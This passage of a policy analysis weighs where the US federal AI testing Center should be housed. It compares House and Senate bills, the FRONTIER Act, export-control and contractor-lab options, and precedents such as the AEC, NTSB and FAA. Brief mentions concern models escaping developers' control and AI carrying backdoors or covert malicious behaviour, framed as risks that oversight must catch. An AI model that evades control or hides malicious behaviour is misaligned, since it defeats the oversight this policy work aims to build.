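The bill would expire after five years, but its funding runs through the 2032 fiscal year. If it became law in early 2027, the Center would lose its statutory basis in early 2032, with more than half of the last budget year left. A later Congress could renew it. Until then, the approaching expiry would make it harder to recruit people for long projects, which codification is partly supposed to make easier.

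#### The transfer study

The House Science Committee's text of the bill lets the commerce secretary decide whether to conduct a transfer study and sets no deadline for starting one, although Transformer reported that the bill "calls for" the study. If the secretary conducted one, the results would have to reach the House and Senate committees within 30 days of completion.

The study would compare NIST with only two alternatives, moving the Center to another Commerce agency or making it a separate Commerce agency, and would not consider Energy, War or State. It would also recommend changes to the Center's powers and budget. A commerce secretary is an odd person to ask, since the department would be judging whether its own arrangements should change. An outside body such as the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, could compare all the candidates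 with less at stake.

#### Its prospects

The committee vote was still the last recorded action on H.R. 9363 in early August, according to the bill-tracking website Modern Action. The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by the start of December. Obernolte has meanwhile been working on a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, which he introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and it has run into a dispute over how far federal law should override state law, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

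If H.R. 9363 doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate under Democratic control. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This need not hurt the Center, because the committee's Democrats voted for the bill and Lofgren wanted to spend more. But reintroduction would reopen the bill's terms, including the choice of host.

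### The Senate's alternative

Republican senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act in February 2026. The bill would also establish the Center by statute in NIST, but with a different mission, which would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.

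| | House bill, June 2026 text | Senate bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Measure risks to national and economic security | Help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
| Voluntary model tests | By the Center, classified or unclassified | By a joint NIST and Energy programme, at classified facilities where necessary |
| Specially paid experts | 15 for the Center | 30 for all of NIST |
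| Companies' confidential material | No government may use it to regulate the activity concerned | Only the company and the Center may see it |
| Enforcement | None | No new authority |
| End date | Five years after enactment | None for the Center, seven years for the joint programme |

The most interesting part of the U.S. Senate bill for the choice of host is a joint programme between NIST and the Department of Energy, which would use NIST's measurement methods and the national laboratories' computers. The two agencies would give priority to security weaknesses, including AI systems' ability to mount cyberattacks on their own, and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The senators evidently thought that NIST needed help with this work, but they proposed a partnership rather than moving the Center to another agency.

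The secrecy rules fit poorly with that plan. In the joint programme, only NIST and the company that had marked material confidential could see it. Read literally, that rule would exclude Energy's own scientists, even when the test took place in one of their laboratories. Other agencies would receive only aggregated information with identifying details removed. Companies might like this strictness, but an official deciding about a particular model would learn little from an average of several.

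The Senate bill would also spread the Center thinly by giving it 17 functions. Some are close to its present work, such as supporting red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Others are far from it, such as methods for labelling AI-generated images, ways to use AI against fraud, and a list of occupations that should get priority for training. But the Center would have no expiry date, so its legal position would be more secure than under the House bill.

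### Standards and security testing under one roof

The two bills reflect a disagreement about what the Center is for. At a House hearing in January 2026, Kratsios said it should above all concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. He argued that good standards would help AI spread through many industries. Obernolte put more weight on evaluating models. MeriTalk reported that he called this work "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", the agencies that oversee particular industries.

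Kratsios's view makes NIST the obvious host, and a modest budget might be enough. Obernolte's view requires NIST to take on larger and less familiar work. The two views were closer by July, when Kratsios spoke of recruiting talented people for "the important work of testing and evaluation". He may have changed his mind after the trouble over Mythos, or he may have been answering a different question.

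There is a good case for keeping standards-writing and testing together. People who write a standard for testing AI should have tested some themselves, because many problems appear only in practice. For instance, a chemistry benchmark may turn out to measure how well a model follows formatting instructions instead of its ability in chemistry. Testers benefit too, because if developers and the Center use the same methods, the Center can check a company's own results without starting from scratch.

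Speed is one reason to separate evaluation from standards-writing. Standards usually depend on broad agreement, which can take years, while developers release new models every few months. Another reason is that the Senate bill would create a consortium that includes AI developers and require the director to consult it at least every quarter. Such consultation is sensible when writing standards that developers will adopt voluntarily, but awkward when about to report that a member's model is dangerous.

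Secrecy causes the most serious difficulty, one NIST has faced before. In 2013, press reports suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a method of generating random numbers that NIST had approved for encryption. NIST advised people to stop using the method, but the episode damaged confidence in its other encryption standards. People accept a technical standard more readily when they can inspect how it was developed. If the Center worked more closely with intelligence agencies, foreign companies might wonder whether its advice on AI security served a hidden purpose.

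These objections apply more to some standards than to others. Methods for testing models belong with the people who do the testing, and the Center can publish most of them without revealing secrets. Labels for AI-generated images have much less to do with the Center's tests, so another part of NIST could handle them. The House bill comes closer to this division than the Senate bill, because it keeps NIST's laboratories mainly responsible for standards and has the Center assist them.

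Classified testing remains the weakest part of the case for NIST. The Center already borrows secure rooms and cleared experts from other agencies, although it has to wait its turn. If it moved to a department with its own secure facilities, it would have to borrow NIST's measurement scientists instead, which would probably work less well. Testers need a secure room only while a test is running, but they should involve a statistician from the start, when they decide how many attempts to give the model and what would count as a dangerous result.

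## A separate Commerce agency, or a place beside export controls

The smallest move the Center could make is to leave NIST but stay in the Department of Commerce. It would keep the same secretary and appropriations subcommittee, and probably most of its agreements with developers. The benefit would depend mainly on whether Congress also gave it power over AI companies, because NIST can easily host a testing office but would make an awkward regulator.

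### What leaving NIST would change

If the Center were a separate agency, its director would answer directly to the commerce secretary instead of through the head of NIST, so one fewer official could hold back a report. But the director would also have to deal with the secretary without the protection of a NIST head, who can insist that scientists decide what a test result means.

The Center would also get its own line in the department's budget, so it would no longer depend on a NIST director's willingness to take money from other laboratories. But it would lose NIST's lawyers, recruiters and computer support staff. Hiring ten replacements at $250,000 each would take a quarter of its $10 million appropriation. At its present size, the Center would probably be worse off on its own.

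A separate agency could take on duties that NIST has good reason to avoid, such as writing binding rules and licensing firms. A June 2026 plan proposes a Center of that kind.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, inviting comments before they formally introduce a bill. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was already sceptical of placing strict requirements on companies.

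The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish the Center within 60 days but does not specify where in the department, which leaves the choice to the secretary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI read the draft as moving the Center out of NIST, while Cybersecurity Dive wrote that it would codify NIST's Center. Bullock's reading fits the rest of the draft better, since the Center would write regulations and "collaborate" with NIST's laboratories. However, the Center's director would publish some of those regulations on a NIST website.

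The draft would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Lori Trahan's office, calls this an order of magnitude more than the Center's "current $15M appropriation", but it is less than seven times as much. The $15 million seems to include the federal loan. The $100 million would also have to pay for the Center's new regulatory work, so the testing budget would grow by less.

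The Center could also charge fees to the auditors it licensed and to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fees could not exceed its costs, and it could spend them without waiting for Congress. An agency funded partly by fees from a few companies may become reluctant to upset them. That risk is smaller with mandatory fees than with voluntary payments, because a company that disliked the Center's findings would still owe the money.

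The draft's pay provisions are more generous than those in Obernolte's later bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Both would allow salaries up to the vice president's, but the draft doesn't limit how many technical experts could earn them. Under the draft, the secretary would also appoint the Center's entire staff, including a director with no fixed term. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the arrangement for the director to the Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. The Center would therefore depend less on NIST and more on the secretary.

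The draft lists 27 duties for the agency, compared with 17 in the Senate bill. Of the new duties, collecting accident reports and licensing auditors matter most for the choice of host.

#### Incident reports

A developer would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Center, or 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Examples include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the failure of a safeguard, and a loss of control over the model.

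According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, both kinds of report would go to the Center, but the draft sends the urgent ones to a law enforcement agency and exempts them from the 15-day rule. Under a literal reading of the draft, the Center might never officially hear about the most dangerous incidents. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it would matter because a law enforcement agency is unlikely to know why a model behaved as it did.

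#### Private auditors

Within a year after the law is enacted, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a private auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organization, and repeat the audit every six months. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its published plan for managing catastrophic risks and whether the plan was good enough. Trahan's office preferred private auditors because it considered them more agile than a federal regulator.

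Each auditor would need a licence from the Center. The auditor would submit its benchmarks and methods, and the director would have to find them adequate and the auditor independent of the AI industry. The director would have to revoke the licence if the auditor lost that independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to be poorly safeguarded. Audit reports would go to the director, who could order extra audits and refer matters to the attorney general. Violations of the reporting rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

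### Why licensing is an argument for leaving NIST

NIST has some relevant experience because it already accredits testing laboratories, but that programme is voluntary and a company can usually do without accreditation. Under the draft, an auditor without a licence could not lawfully audit frontier developers, and one that lost its licence might well sue. Every such dispute would set NIST against an industry whose trust its other laboratories need.

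Auditors would also apply a standard that requires much more than measurement. The draft treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, meaning certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A NIST scientist can estimate how often a model gives useful help with a weapon, but deciding whether its benefits to medicine or business justify that risk is a political judgement. The Center would have to make a version of that judgement each time it approved an auditor's methods.

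Licensing is a good reason to keep the regulator out of NIST, but a weaker reason to move the testers. Under the draft, the same office would ask developers for models with their safeguards removed, license the developers' auditors, and report violations to the attorney general. Moving that office out of NIST would protect NIST's reputation, but it would not protect developers' willingness to share their models.

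To reassure developers, the draft, like Obernolte's later bill, limits the use of information companies give the Center to regulate them. But the clause covers information provided under any of the Center's listed duties, including running the audit system. Read broadly, it could stop the Center from acting on the audits it must collect. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, but it would be simpler for Congress to have one office gather information from companies and another regulate them.

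### Bullock's assessment

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. His main argument for the draft is that Congress should start building the agency before it knows exactly what the agency will have to do. AI might require serious federal regulation within ten years, or even two, and an agency cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months.

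He also valued the power to write detailed rules. An Illinois law requires audits of AI developers but doesn't explicitly authorize anyone to make its vague standards more specific. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. Federal rules on conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an audit could limit that.

Bullock found a serious gap in enforcement. A developer could be penalised for failing to hire an auditor or denying it access to records, but one that hired an auditor and gave it access might be free to ignore its advice. Trahan's office told him it might be willing to fix this. His decisive objection was that, for three years, the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, which he thought would block many future safety laws as well as existing ones.

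He also doubted that Lutnick, who has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, would make the work a priority. He answered that the legal powers would still be there if political pressure grew later. But the section establishing the Center would expire three years after enactment, so if Congress had passed the draft in early 2027, a new administration taking office in January 2029 would have had only about a year to use the Center.

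### How the draft came apart

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it into 11 bills instead, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The split also divided the Center's proposed work. The AI Security and Innovation Act kept testing in NIST and replaced the move with an optional study. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, covered incident reports and auditors.

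The FRONTIER Act would give the regulatory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. This official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license auditors. The heads of NIST and BIS are also under secretaries, but they need Senate confirmation, whereas the commerce secretary would appoint this official.

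Separating the regulator from the testers removes much of the case for moving the Center, because developers could share a model with NIST without handing it to the office that polices them. But the new office might be weak, a complaint made in the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The post also describes a power for the commerce secretary, absent from the June draft's provisions on the Center, to issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even one used only inside the company.

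The secretary would need technical evidence at short notice to issue an emergency order, and the Center would be the obvious place in Commerce to get it. But if both bills passed unchanged, the secretary might have no clear right to act on a report of a dangerous model, because the AI Security and Innovation Act limits the use of companies' information. The sponsors would need to decide whether the Center's own test results count as information from the company.

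Obernolte told Saxena he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the pieces could be combined into one bill for a vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, which would give the regulator even more technical work.

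### The Bureau of Industry and Security as host

BIS has the legal power that the Center lacks. It can restrict exports of technology, and giving a foreigner access to it can count as an export even inside the United States. This is how the Commerce Department could force Anthropic to withdraw a model from everyone. BIS also has investigators, and it works with the intelligence agencies to learn who is trying to obtain American technology and why.

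An evaluator and an export bureau could help each other, since BIS needs to know whether a model or chip gives its user a capability worth controlling, and the Center needs to know which capabilities hostile governments are looking for. Their work overlaps most on foreign open-weight models. If a Chinese model were unexpectedly good, BIS would want to know whether its developer had used restricted chips.

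Most of the Center's work would fit less well. Export law deals with things that go to foreigners, but an American criminal could use a model to attack an American hospital, and a model could escape its developer's control without anyone exporting anything. Bullock called the powers Commerce used in June ad hoc, possibly open to legal challenge, and not designed for frontier AI. BIS also has only a few hundred employees to control exports of everything from machine tools to semiconductors, so a small group of AI testers there could easily end up working mostly on chip licences.

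The effect on developers is a more serious problem, since BIS could stop a company from selling a model abroad after the company had volunteered it for testing. Congress could forbid BIS to use test results to block exports, but then BIS would gain little from having the testers in-house. If Congress allowed it, companies would have a good reason to stop volunteering, and the government would have to make testing compulsory.

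The bureau's recent work on chips has also been politically fraught. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite. They also cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, on suspicion of smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department put export restrictions on Megaspeed in November 2026.

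This shows the pressure an evaluator in BIS would face, though it doesn't prove that a company's lobbying changed a decision. A finding about one model could decide whether a company kept a foreign market. A separate agency would be further from licensing decisions but would still answer to the same secretary.

### The review office proposed in 2024

The four senators' framework of April 2024 left the choice of host open, but they settled on Commerce later that year. On 19 December, they and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that would put a regulator beside BIS, according to her office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

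The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. An under secretary with national security experience, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would have led the office. It would have had to coordinate with eight agencies, including BIS, NIST, the NNSA and the NSA, and each would have lent it at least one employee for a year or more.

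The bill applied to models that developers had trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and that were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology and cyber operations. The process would have worked as follows:

1. The office designs a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It compares what someone could do with the model against what the same person could do without it.
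2. The developer runs the test on its own model and sends in the results before release.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days, and may ask for more material.
4. If the developer has not done enough to reduce a risk to national security, the office may prohibit the model's release. It has to explain why.
5. The developer may ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Each has a 90-day limit.

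Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The text does not expressly require a developer to wait while the office decides, although the secretary could have set timetables by regulation. This gap would have been important because developers cannot easily recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The senators' bill would have left the Center in NIST. The Center could have advised developers and the new office on reducing risks, but it would not have decided whether models could be released. BIS would have used its experience to help write the reporting procedures and the rules for how chip sellers and cloud companies check their foreign customers, but it would not have been in charge of the models.

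This design has strengths for an office that can block a product. Senate confirmation gives the head some standing, and the right to a written explanation and an appeal protects companies from arbitrary decisions. But appeals would have gone to the secretary, giving a determined company a second chance to lobby. The office would also have relied heavily on developers' own tests. The bill authorized $50 million, without saying for how many years, and would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

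The American AI Security Act, the November 2026 bill that would send models to the NSA, would also keep the regulatory role in Commerce. The department would write the rules, and the NSA would normally have 30 days for each review, MeriTalk reported. Commerce would no longer need the Center to do the reviews.

### A contractor-run laboratory

Under all these bills, the evaluator would have to compete for staff with AI companies that can pay far more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes leaving the Center where it is and building a laboratory outside the civil service. Commerce would sponsor the laboratory as a federally funded research and development center, which a university, company or nonprofit runs for the government under a long-term agreement. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute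 of Technology manages, is one example.

The Federation's argument rests largely on pay. It says new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the maximum for most federal employees, and senior researchers five times as much or more. A contractor could pay more than the government, hire faster, and attract researchers who would take a lower salary for the freedom to publish. The laboratory would study how to evaluate models, test them for security risks and respond quickly to new developments. It would also advise on which models or hardware need export controls, so BIS would get technical help without housing the testers.

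The Federation describes a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff that might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department laboratory with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per person, including offices and computers. A laboratory that competed with AI companies for researchers would cost considerably more per person, so $130 million would probably pay for a much smaller staff.

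The laboratory could make a move unnecessary because it would supply most of what NIST cannot, namely a larger staff, higher pay and more computing power. The Center would set its tasks and check its work. Federal procurement rules require the sponsor of such a laboratory to have enough in-house expertise to judge it, and the Federation expects the Center to provide that expertise. Commerce could begin under those rules without a new statute, but it would need money from Congress.

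Developers would still have to agree to let the laboratory test their models, and they might worry that a contractor's staff would move to a competitor. The freedom to publish research might not cover the results of a sensitive test, which the government could still keep secret. The laboratory could advise a regulator but not be one, so it would not replace the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act. The Federation acknowledges that the Energy Department tightened oversight of its own laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and that critics then complained of micromanagement.

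Setting up the laboratory would also take time, because a sponsor has to publish at least three notices over 90 days, show that no existing institution can do the work, and choose an operator. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to establish, including Commerce's only current one, which works on cybersecurity. If Commerce had announced the AI laboratory in December 2026, the laboratory would have opened around the middle of 2028. Until then, the Center would have had to test every model released with its existing staff.

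## Whether a growth mission conflicts with safety

The Center will answer to the Commerce secretary, whose department exists to promote economic growth, whether it stays in NIST, becomes a separate agency or moves beside BIS. In July 2026, the main argument for placing it outside Commerce was that this mission could interfere with safety. Past failures of American regulators give the argument some support. But most of those regulators had to promote an industry and regulate it themselves, and the Center's British counterpart has done well in a department that also has to promote growth.

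### What the argument assumes

Transformer put the argument in a single sentence. To justify a move, it needs five claims:

1. A commerce secretary wants American business to grow, and the president and Congress judge the secretary partly on whether it does.
2. An unfavourable test can hurt growth in the short term, by delaying a product or embarrassing a leading American company.
3. The secretary controls things the Center cannot do without, such as its money and its director.
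4. The secretary will therefore press the Center to soften its findings, delay them or avoid tests that might go badly, or its staff will do so without being asked.
5. Another department would put the Center under less pressure.

Few people would dispute that commerce secretaries care about growth, that bad evaluation results can hurt a company, or that a department has power over the offices it houses. Evidence is needed to show whether a secretary would interfere. Moving the Center would be pointless unless another department had less of a conflict, yet that claim gets the least attention. Energy promotes AI for its own purposes and War buys it, so neither would be a disinterested host.

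The strong version of the argument is that a growth department cannot put safety first, which one good counterexample would refute. The weak version is that such a department will often be tempted to put safety second. This is much easier to believe, but it may only show that the Center needs better legal protection where it is.

It also matters whether the office itself must both promote the industry and look for dangers, or only looks for dangers within a department that promotes the industry. Splitting the office's duties could address the first conflict, and moving the office could address the second. Yet people often cite failures of offices with a dual mandate as evidence about departments.

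### How pressure could reach a finding

A secretary who disliked the Center's findings could weaken it without cutting its budget, by never asking Congress for more money. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary thrift. But the Center's small budget is weak evidence of such a motive, because House appropriators set the ceiling that has prevented larger sums.

Appointments give a secretary more direct control. The secretary can choose a director who avoids trouble with industry, or leave the post empty. The head of NIST has also served as the Center's acting director since the last one resigned, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Someone with another full-time job has little time to defend a report. But the White House removed Collin Burns in April, so the best-known interference with the Center's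 leadership doesn't seem to have come from the department's growth mission.

The choice of tests may matter even more, because officials can avoid embarrassing results by not running a test. In its June 2025 statement, the Commerce Department told the Center to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. It listed no matching task for American systems, although Biden's 2024 memorandum had asked for tests of malicious behaviour. An employee who followed the list exactly would check a Chinese model for hidden misbehaviour but could skip that check for an American one. The list doesn't forbid checking American models, and the Center's staff may well do so.

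Selective publication would produce a similar imbalance. In September 2025 the Center published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance. Publishing bad results for a foreign competitor suits a department with a growth mission, but publishing them for OpenAI or Google does not. If the department published only the foreign results, it would mislead readers even if every report was accurate.

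Self-censorship is the hardest kind of pressure to detect. Staff who expect trouble may drop a test or choose a milder word, and there will be no order for an investigator to find. Lutnick's language could encourage this, because an employee could easily guess from it which results he would welcome. The department called the reformed office "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its statement, and Lutnick announced that the office would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI.

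The department also made the Center "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. The Center's staff therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they test, which gives them a reason to be cautious about issuing a harsh finding. But this pressure comes from the voluntary agreements and the Center's own duties, so it would remain if the Center moved to Energy or War.

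The Mythos affair does not fit well with the argument that a growth mission conflicts with safety. Commerce, which has a growth mission, took an American company's models off the market. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. Commerce was probably following the president's wishes rather than making its own trade-off between safety and growth. Even so, much of the pressure on behalf of business came from outside the department, and officials in the same positions could press any other host of the evaluator.

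### The case that safety helps growth

Lutnick's statement contains a brief answer to the argument that a growth mission conflicts with safety. He expected AI advances to improve both economic and national security, and wanted the Center to help with "harnessing and securing" commercial systems. On this view, customers buy more AI when they have reason to trust it, so a department that promotes growth has its own motive to look for faults in AI systems.

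British ministers have made the same case more explicitly. They launched a £5 million fund for AI security research as a way to strengthen public confidence and so spread AI through the economy, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Some companies seem to agree. In 2026, OpenAI asked American policymakers to give the Center more money and support, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI may have hoped that federal tests would prevent stricter laws, but it evidently didn't think an evaluator was bad for business.

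The case that safety testing helps growth is convincing for dangers to the customer but much weaker for dangers to other people. A bank will not buy a model that leaks its records, so a test that finds the leak helps whoever sells a safer model. But if a model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims are not its customers, and sales may not suffer until after an attack. Much of the harm from biological, chemical and cyber weapons, the Center's main subjects, would fall on people who had no part in buying or selling the model.

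Delaying an AI model's release costs money immediately, but the disaster that the delay could prevent might never happen, or might happen after the secretary has left office. A secretary could therefore sincerely believe that safety supports growth and still undervalue the most important tests.

### Four American precedents

#### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress established the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging its use and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the AEC's regulatory work. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC's regulators had tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry's growth.

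The same commissioners oversaw both promotion and regulation, and in the early 1970s the division that developed reactors also controlled research on reactor safety. It gave priority to a new type of reactor, the breeder, while the regulatory staff waited for tests of emergency cooling for the ordinary plants utilities were already building. This is perhaps the closest historical example of a promoter influencing which tests took place.

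By 1974, critics had complained for years that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules were too lax to prevent an accident or limit the harm from one. The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on 11 October 1974, divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Both began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Safety was only one of Congress's reasons for the change, as it also wanted to bring scattered energy research together.

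On its official blog, the NRC (2014) credited the separation with ensuring "credible oversight of the nuclear industry", though the agency was judging its own creation. In March 1979, four years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, under the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. Congress had removed the duty to promote nuclear power, but the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of their habits.

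#### The accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a closer match for the Center because it investigates and advises but does not regulate. Congress established it in 1966 inside the new Department of Transportation. The board was formally independent, but the department did much of its administrative and accounting work, according to *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Commerce's report on the bill to separate the two.

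The investigators often had to ask whether the department's own agencies had done their jobs, and the answers could be awkward. For example, the committee reported that in early 1974 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one of those agencies, examined 70 shipments of dangerous cargo and found 240 violations. About 90% of the shipments it inspected broke the rules, and until shortly before then the agency had left full-time positions for this work unfilled.

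The committee's bill removed the NTSB from the department and required its future members to have technical qualifications. It also gave the NTSB its own authorization, starting at $14 million, and required the transportation secretary to answer its recommendations in writing within 60 days, so the secretary could reject a recommendation but not ignore it. These protections are easy to provide, and a version of them could work for the Center under any host.

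In the law that followed, Congress said that the investigators would have to reach conclusions "critical of or adverse to" other agencies and their officials. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's conclusion that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government.

This precedent does concern a department's mission rather than an office with two duties. But the department's main conflict was that it regulated the industries whose accidents the NTSB investigated, so the findings could damage its own reputation. An unfavourable report on an AI model would do Commerce less harm, because Commerce does not yet certify models as safe. That would change under the FRONTIER Act. If an auditor licensed by Commerce approved a model and the Center then found it dangerous, the Center would be criticising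 its own department's system.

#### The Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA's dual mandate lasted longer than the AEC's. A 1958 law required the agency to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety, as Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* explains. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics blamed the agency's conflicting duties.

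Congress slightly cut back the FAA's promotional duty in the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996, which became law on 9 October, less than five months after the crash. The law gave safety the highest priority, but the FAA still had to "encourage" aviation. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address public suspicions of a conflict and did not expect the agency to work differently.

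The independent investigators were probably more useful. In 1997 the NTSB found that the FAA had helped cause the accident by failing to require smoke detection and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. An investigator inside the Transportation Department could have reached the same conclusion, but would have found it harder to publish.

American air travel became much safer after 1996, for many reasons besides the wording of the law. But the FAA still got too close to Boeing. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. It relied on Boeing partly because the company had more engineers who knew the aircraft. The Center depends on AI developers in a similar way, and Congress cannot remove that dependence by rewriting the Center's mission statement or moving it to another department.

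#### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the money they owed the government. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and spilling 4.9 million barrels of oil. President Obama complained of a "scandalously close relationship" between the companies and their regulator. About a month after the explosion, his interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would divide the MMS into three. A revenue office opened in October 2010, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety followed a year later.

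In *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard dissertation on agencies of this kind, Carrigan (2012) doubts that the apparent conflict of missions explains the failure. The staff who collected revenue worked mainly in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the Gulf, and had different skills and computer systems from the safety inspectors. Carrigan found little sign that they had weakened the inspectors.

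Leasing and regulation were much more closely connected, so a conflict between them was possible. Even there, Carrigan traced the preference for drilling largely to politicians. A regulator that put caution first would have had to resist both Congress and the White House. Regulation was a primary focus of more than 20 congressional hearings in the agency's first 13 years, but an important subject in only one during the next 15. In 1995 Congress gave companies financial relief to encourage deep-water drilling, and in 2006 it told the agency to try to lease almost six million acres within a year.

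Interior had also tried separation earlier. Until 1982, one bureau handled the work before a lease and another managed the lease afterwards. They duplicated some tasks, neglected others and fought over jurisdiction, and Watt combined the work partly to stop this. After the 2010 split, all three successors stayed inside Interior, which continued to lease the seabed and collect the revenue. Salazar evidently thought it was enough to separate the offices without moving the safety regulator to another department.

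Japan went further after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Its nuclear safety agency had been part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. That August, the government announced that it would transfer oversight to the Environment Ministry. Japan's earlier arrangement resembles a safety office in Commerce more closely than any of the American regulators do, because the growth mission belonged to the parent ministry. But the Japanese agency could restrict power companies, and the Center has no such power over AI developers.

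### Why an evaluator is different

The AEC, the FAA and the MMS could all impose costs on companies directly, so every strict decision risked slowing the growth they were supposed to encourage. The Center only reports what it finds, and a secretary who wants a model released can disregard the report. There is therefore less reason to pressure the people who write it, and they would probably face less pressure than these three cases suggest.

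They may also understate how easily the Center could put growth ahead of safety. A regulator normally has to issue a decision when it approves a reactor or an aircraft, and opponents can read the reasons and challenge them in court. If the Center tests a model and publishes nothing, outsiders may never learn about the test.

Even the NTSB has the advantage that everyone knows when an aircraft has crashed and expects an explanation. The Center tests models before release, when perhaps only the developer and a few officials know about a problem. To give the Center similar protection, Congress would at least have to require it to disclose which models it had tested and summarise the results within a fixed time. Otherwise, a formally independent Center could still keep quiet to avoid losing access to developers.

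### Carrigan's research on competing mandates

Individual disasters are a biased sample, because nobody investigates a dual mandate that works. Carrigan therefore compared 144 federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 programmes between 2002 and 2008. He used the part of the score that measured how far each programme had achieved its goals, from 0 to 100, and averaged it across each agency's programmes, giving larger programmes more weight.

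| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Combines regulation with other functions | 38 | 47.9 |

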